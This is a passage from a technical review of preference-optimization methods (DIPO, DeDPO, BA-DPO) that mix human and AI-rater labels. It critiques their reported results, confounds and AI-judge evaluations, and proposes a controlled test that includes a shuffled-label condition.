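DIPO beat mixed-label IPO in all seven rows, but Sampled IPO beat DIPO in four of them. In the last row, Sampled IPO led DIPO by almost 7 points and also beat DIPO+. Xia and colleagues regard Sampled IPO as not directly comparable because it works offline. A developer choosing a method would still compare the two, and Sampled IPO needs much less computation because it requires no new responses or density ratios.

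Although DIPO is the method with the efficiency theorem, it closed only 12 to 46% of the gap between mixed-label IPO and the oracle. It also did worse than DDPO on the sentiment task, at 87.4% against 93.3%. One cause may be that DIPO was trained for one pass over the data instead of three.

Giving the human labels more influence often helped more than the correction did. In five of the seven rows, switching from DIPO to DIPO+ raised the win rate more than switching from mixed-label IPO to DIPO. This hints that training on human labels alone might have done well, although DIPO+ also halves the relative strength of the KL penalty.

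The dialogue runs used only prompts up to length 128 and responses up to length 32, presumably counted in tokens. Density ratios are much more stable for such short texts, so the results are weak evidence of how DIPO performs on answers of ordinary length.

The models also changed roles between experiments. Qwen3-1.7B was the weak rater in the DDPO test, but in the DIPO tests it supplied the "human" labels for summaries and dialogue and judged the results. In the last two rows, Qwen3-30B-A3B was the weak rater, and gpt-oss-20b supplied the "human" labels and judged the summaries. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b agreed on 78% of pairs. The "human" labels in these tests came from whichever model the researchers chose as the target.

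### DeDPO on image generators

Pham and colleagues included a human-only baseline. They trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL, on 5,000 pairs of images from each of two datasets, FiFA-5K and HPDv2. A random 25% of the pairs kept their human labels, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, labelled the rest. On a held-out sample, the model agreed with people on just over 80% of pairs. The table gives PickScore, averaged over images for 1,632 prompts.

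| Model and dataset | Human labels alone (25%) | DPO, mixed labels | DeDPO | Human labels on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, FiFA-5K | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| SDXL, FiFA-5K | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| SD1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

DeDPO beat the human-only baseline in all four rows. This is the best published evidence for residual correction, but the gains are modest. On PickScore's scale, a difference of 0.15 between two images means that the higher-scoring one is predicted to be preferred about 54% of the time.

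On HPDv2, the gains shrank to 0.05–0.07. For SD1.5, mixed-label DPO scored slightly higher than DeDPO, and using four times as many human labels made no difference. Because extra human labels did not help in this setup, it cannot show whether AI labels can replace them.

Pham and colleagues ran 15 tests with different random seeds to measure chance variation. DeDPO's PickScore had a standard deviation of 0.008 for SD1.5 and 0.009 for SDXL, far below the FiFA-5K gains. But they call these "test runs", so they probably repeated only the image generation, not the training. If so, the standard deviations don't include the variation from retraining or from drawing a different 25% of pairs for human labelling.

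Another result casts doubt on the explanation for the main reported gain. Pham and colleagues also tried CLIP as the rater. CLIP is an older model that scores how well an image matches a text, and it agreed with people on only about 50% of pairs, no better than chance. DeDPO still scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels for SD1.5 on FiFA-5K, almost the same as with Qwen's. Labels this inaccurate are unlikely to have supplied what the 25% of human labels lacked.

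The gain is also larger than expected from the variance formula. For estimating an average, 1,250 human labels combined with 3,750 AI labels at 80% agreement are about as precise as 1,470 human labels alone, but DeDPO matched a model trained on 5,000 human labels. The enlarged targets may explain part of this difference. When people label a quarter of the pairs, a pair whose human and AI labels conflict gets a target of 4 or −3, which pushes the policy harder than an ordinary label does.

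The other three settings fit the theory better. With CLIP's labels, DeDPO scored the same as the human-only baseline for SDXL on FiFA-5K, and slightly below it for both models on HPDv2. Qwen's labels raised the score for SDXL on FiFA-5K from 22.57 to 22.83, so the content of the AI labels seems to have mattered in that setting.

### Adding more AI labels

Pham and colleagues held the number of human labels fixed at about 1,250 and increased the number of AI-labelled pairs for SD1.5 from about 3,800 to 98,800. The mixed-label DPO score rose from 21.71 to 21.82 at 8,800 pairs and then fell to 21.69. Pooling should produce this pattern as the human share of the labels drops to about 1%.

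DeDPO stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. The correction prevented the decline, but 26 times as many AI labels brought no lasting gain. That fits the earlier analysis, in which the human labels soon limit the precision.

The largest run is a mild test of overfitting because the policy had little opportunity to memorize individual labels. Its targets on conflicting labels are about 80 and −79, but 1,000 steps with 128 pairs each cover the 100,000 pairs only slightly more than once.

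The score may have reached its ceiling. When the researchers kept the human share at 25% and increased the total from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs, DeDPO's score went from 21.91 to 21.87, despite twenty times as many human labels. They suggest that the larger sets contain more noisy preferences, since FiFA-5K is a filtered selection. Whatever the cause, a flat curve in this set-up is weak evidence about the value of AI labels.

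### Random flips compared with a real rater

Pham and colleagues also compared DeDPO with three methods meant to tolerate wrong labels: label smoothing, IPO and distributionally robust optimization. They ran each method with Qwen's labels and again with the human labels after flipping 20% of them at random, which gives about the same error rate as Qwen's.

| PickScore, SD1.5 on FiFA-5K | Robust optimization | Label smoothing | IPO | DPO, mixed labels | DeDPO |
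|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's labels | 21.63 | 21.64 | 21.52 | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| 20% random flips | 21.66 | 21.62 | 21.51 | 21.49 | 21.72 |

DeDPO came first in both rows. The comparison leaves out robust DPO, the method that should handle random flips best.

With random flips, DeDPO scored 21.72, below the 21.76 achieved with human labels alone. The main DDPO tests also used random flips, so DDPO might have done worse than a human-only baseline there too.

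Mixed-label DPO did better with Qwen's systematic errors than with random ones. This is consistent with the earlier argument that systematic bias is more harmful, because that argument concerns the result of training on plentiful data. In a short run, random flips weaken the training signal, so the policy improves less. PickScore is a general quality score, so it favors a strong training signal but may barely reflect the bias that a correction is supposed to remove, such as a preference for one artistic style.

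### What the scores measure

The evaluations of DDPO, DIPO and DeDPO described here all rely on AI raters or learned scores. PickScore at least has a connection to the relevant people's preferences, because its developers trained it on human choices from Pick-a-Pic, one of the source datasets for FiFA-5K.

Pham and colleagues also had an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare SDXL images for 200 prompts. On general preference and visual appeal, it chose DeDPO's image about 57% of the time and the image from the fully human-labelled model 27 to 31% of the time; the rest were ties. PickScore, by contrast, showed no difference between these two models. If human labels define the target, there is no obvious reason for a corrected model to beat one trained on four times as many human labels.

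Gemini, the judge, may share some preferences with Qwen, the rater. When Pham and colleagues examined pairs on which Qwen and people disagreed, Qwen favoured images that followed the prompt and the requested style, while people often chose the more photorealistic image, even if it left out details. In their sample images, DeDPO rendered small details of the prompt better than the fully human-labelled model did, although Gemini rated the two about equal on following the prompt. If the improvement is real, it seems to reflect Qwen's preferences remaining after the correction more than a closer match to human preferences, though users may still like the images better.

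### Measuring a planted bias directly

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses a design that avoids several of these problems. The researchers ended every response in a preference dataset with a signature whose first name suggests a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then judged the pairs. For each attribute, they favoured one group of names by an average of about 1 in log-odds. The reference policy used the groups about equally, so the researchers could measure the learned bias from the probabilities the trained policy gave to the names.

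After ordinary DPO, a 0.5-billion-parameter model gave woman-coded names a probability of 0.96. That is about 3.3 in log-odds, so training roughly tripled the annotators' bias. BA-DPO, which fits a separate bias parameter for each attribute the developer specifies, reduced this probability to about 0.55. Across both attributes and a second, 8-billion-parameter model, it removed 81 to 95% of the shift. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

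The researchers also used 30,847 judgments by 227 real annotators. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. R-DPO, an existing length correction, removed 77% of the increase but overshot, so the policy undervalued long answers by the annotators' own standard. A learned score like the one used to judge the 8-billion-parameter models would penalize a successful length correction, because that score rose roughly in line with answer length, from 4.9 for the reference policy to 6.7 for the policy with the longest answers.

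The BA-DPO experiments do not show whether residual correction works, because Ferrara and colleagues did not test DDPO or DeDPO in their main comparisons, and their biased annotators are people or simulations of people. Their method has no trusted labels, so it cannot distinguish a shared bias from a real preference. By default, it keeps the reference policy's rate for the attribute. They note that a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased could set the right rate, which is the information residual correction uses.

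### Replications and human evaluations

A brief search in October 2026 found no independent replication of DDPO, DIPO or DeDPO. It also found no human evaluation of models trained with them, and no test on language models larger than 1.5 billion parameters.

The closest human evaluation tested a related method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes using a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to extend a few original labels to many other pairs. With IPO, people preferred the model trained on probe labels in 76.2% of comparisons with a model trained on 50,000 original labels, a hundred times as many as the probe used. With DPO, they preferred the same kind of baseline to the probe-labelled model. Human and AI judges agreed on which model was better in all six comparisons, which is mildly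 reassuring about AI judges. But the evaluation was small and did not test a corrected loss.

Du and colleagues had real human votes and a human-only baseline, but trained no language model.

### A test that would isolate the correction

A better test would start with pairs that several people have labelled and a real AI rater with a known bias, for instance towards length. The researchers would then train five policies from the same starting model:

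1. DPO on a small random sample of human labels.
2. DPO on that sample pooled with the AI labels.
3. The corrected loss with the same human and AI labels.
4. The corrected loss after shuffling the AI labels among the pairs.
5. DPO with human labels on every pair.

The important control is shuffling the AI labels, which keeps the extra pairs and the enlarged targets but breaks the connection between each label and the pair it describes. If a policy trained with shuffled labels does as well as one trained with the real AI labels, the gain comes from the human labels or from the enlarged targets, which push the policy harder. If the real AI labels beat both the shuffled ones and the human-only baseline, the AI rater's judgments contributed to the gain.

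The researchers would have to tune $\beta$ and the training length separately for each method and compare policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Otherwise a method could score higher simply because its policy moved further from the reference. They should also repeat the test with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 human labels, and draw a new human sample each time they retrain, because the correction depends on which pairs people happened to label.

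People from the same population as the annotators should judge the results without knowing which policy wrote which response. Detecting a win rate of 53% with 80% power takes about 2,200 independent comparisons. The researchers should also measure the length bias itself. A successful correction would bring the policy's preference for long answers to that of the policy trained only on human labels. That preference may be above zero, since people may like some long answers for good reasons.
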